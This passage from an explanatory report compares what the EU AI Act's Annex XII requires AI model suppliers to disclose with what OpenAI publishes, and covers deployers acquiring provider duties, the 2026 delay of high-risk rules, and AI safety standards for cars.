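| What a deployer needs | Minimum under Annex XII | OpenAI's publications |
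|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for each kind of task | Not listed | Rates for each kind of misbehaviour, with no breakdown by task |
| How testers chose the demands | Type and origin of test data, where applicable | Difficult prompts, replayed ChatGPT conversations and employees' coding tasks |
| What counted as a failure | Not listed | OpenAI's own criteria, which can leave out errors that matter to a deployer |
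| Results from products like its own | Not listed | The main study excluded use through the API |

OpenAI has published more about failure rates than the list requires, but not enough for the shop to calculate its own rate. An acceptable use policy doesn't provide the missing information either, because it sets out which uses the supplier allows, and these may include uses that nobody has tested.

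The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs or decides who can have a loan (European Commission, *AI Act*). *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) says a deployer can acquire a provider's duties by selling another company's system under its own name, modifying the system substantially or putting it to a high-risk use. A recruitment agency would be putting a system to a high-risk use if it turned a general chatbot into a CV sorter.

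The agency would then have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, although Annex XII doesn't require the model's supplier to provide an accuracy figure. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The agency could use that agreement to ask for test results for each task, but it would still have to test the model on its own applicants' CVs.

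In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, explains that it delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products, without withdrawing any rule already in force. These dates now apply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026:

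| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### Safety standards for AI

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A high-risk system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first of these standards, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points providers of these models to a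 code of practice, which doesn't create the same presumption.

Carmakers have more detailed guidance. ISO 26262, which accepts proven-in-use arguments for existing software, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. A vision model may misread an unusual road sign without malfunctioning in this sense, because its code and hardware can be working as intended. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, where a function isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and explains how to build a convincing safety argument for an AI component, while UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind such arguments. A carmaker that reuses a pre-trained vision model would still have to supply that evidence for its own cameras and roads.
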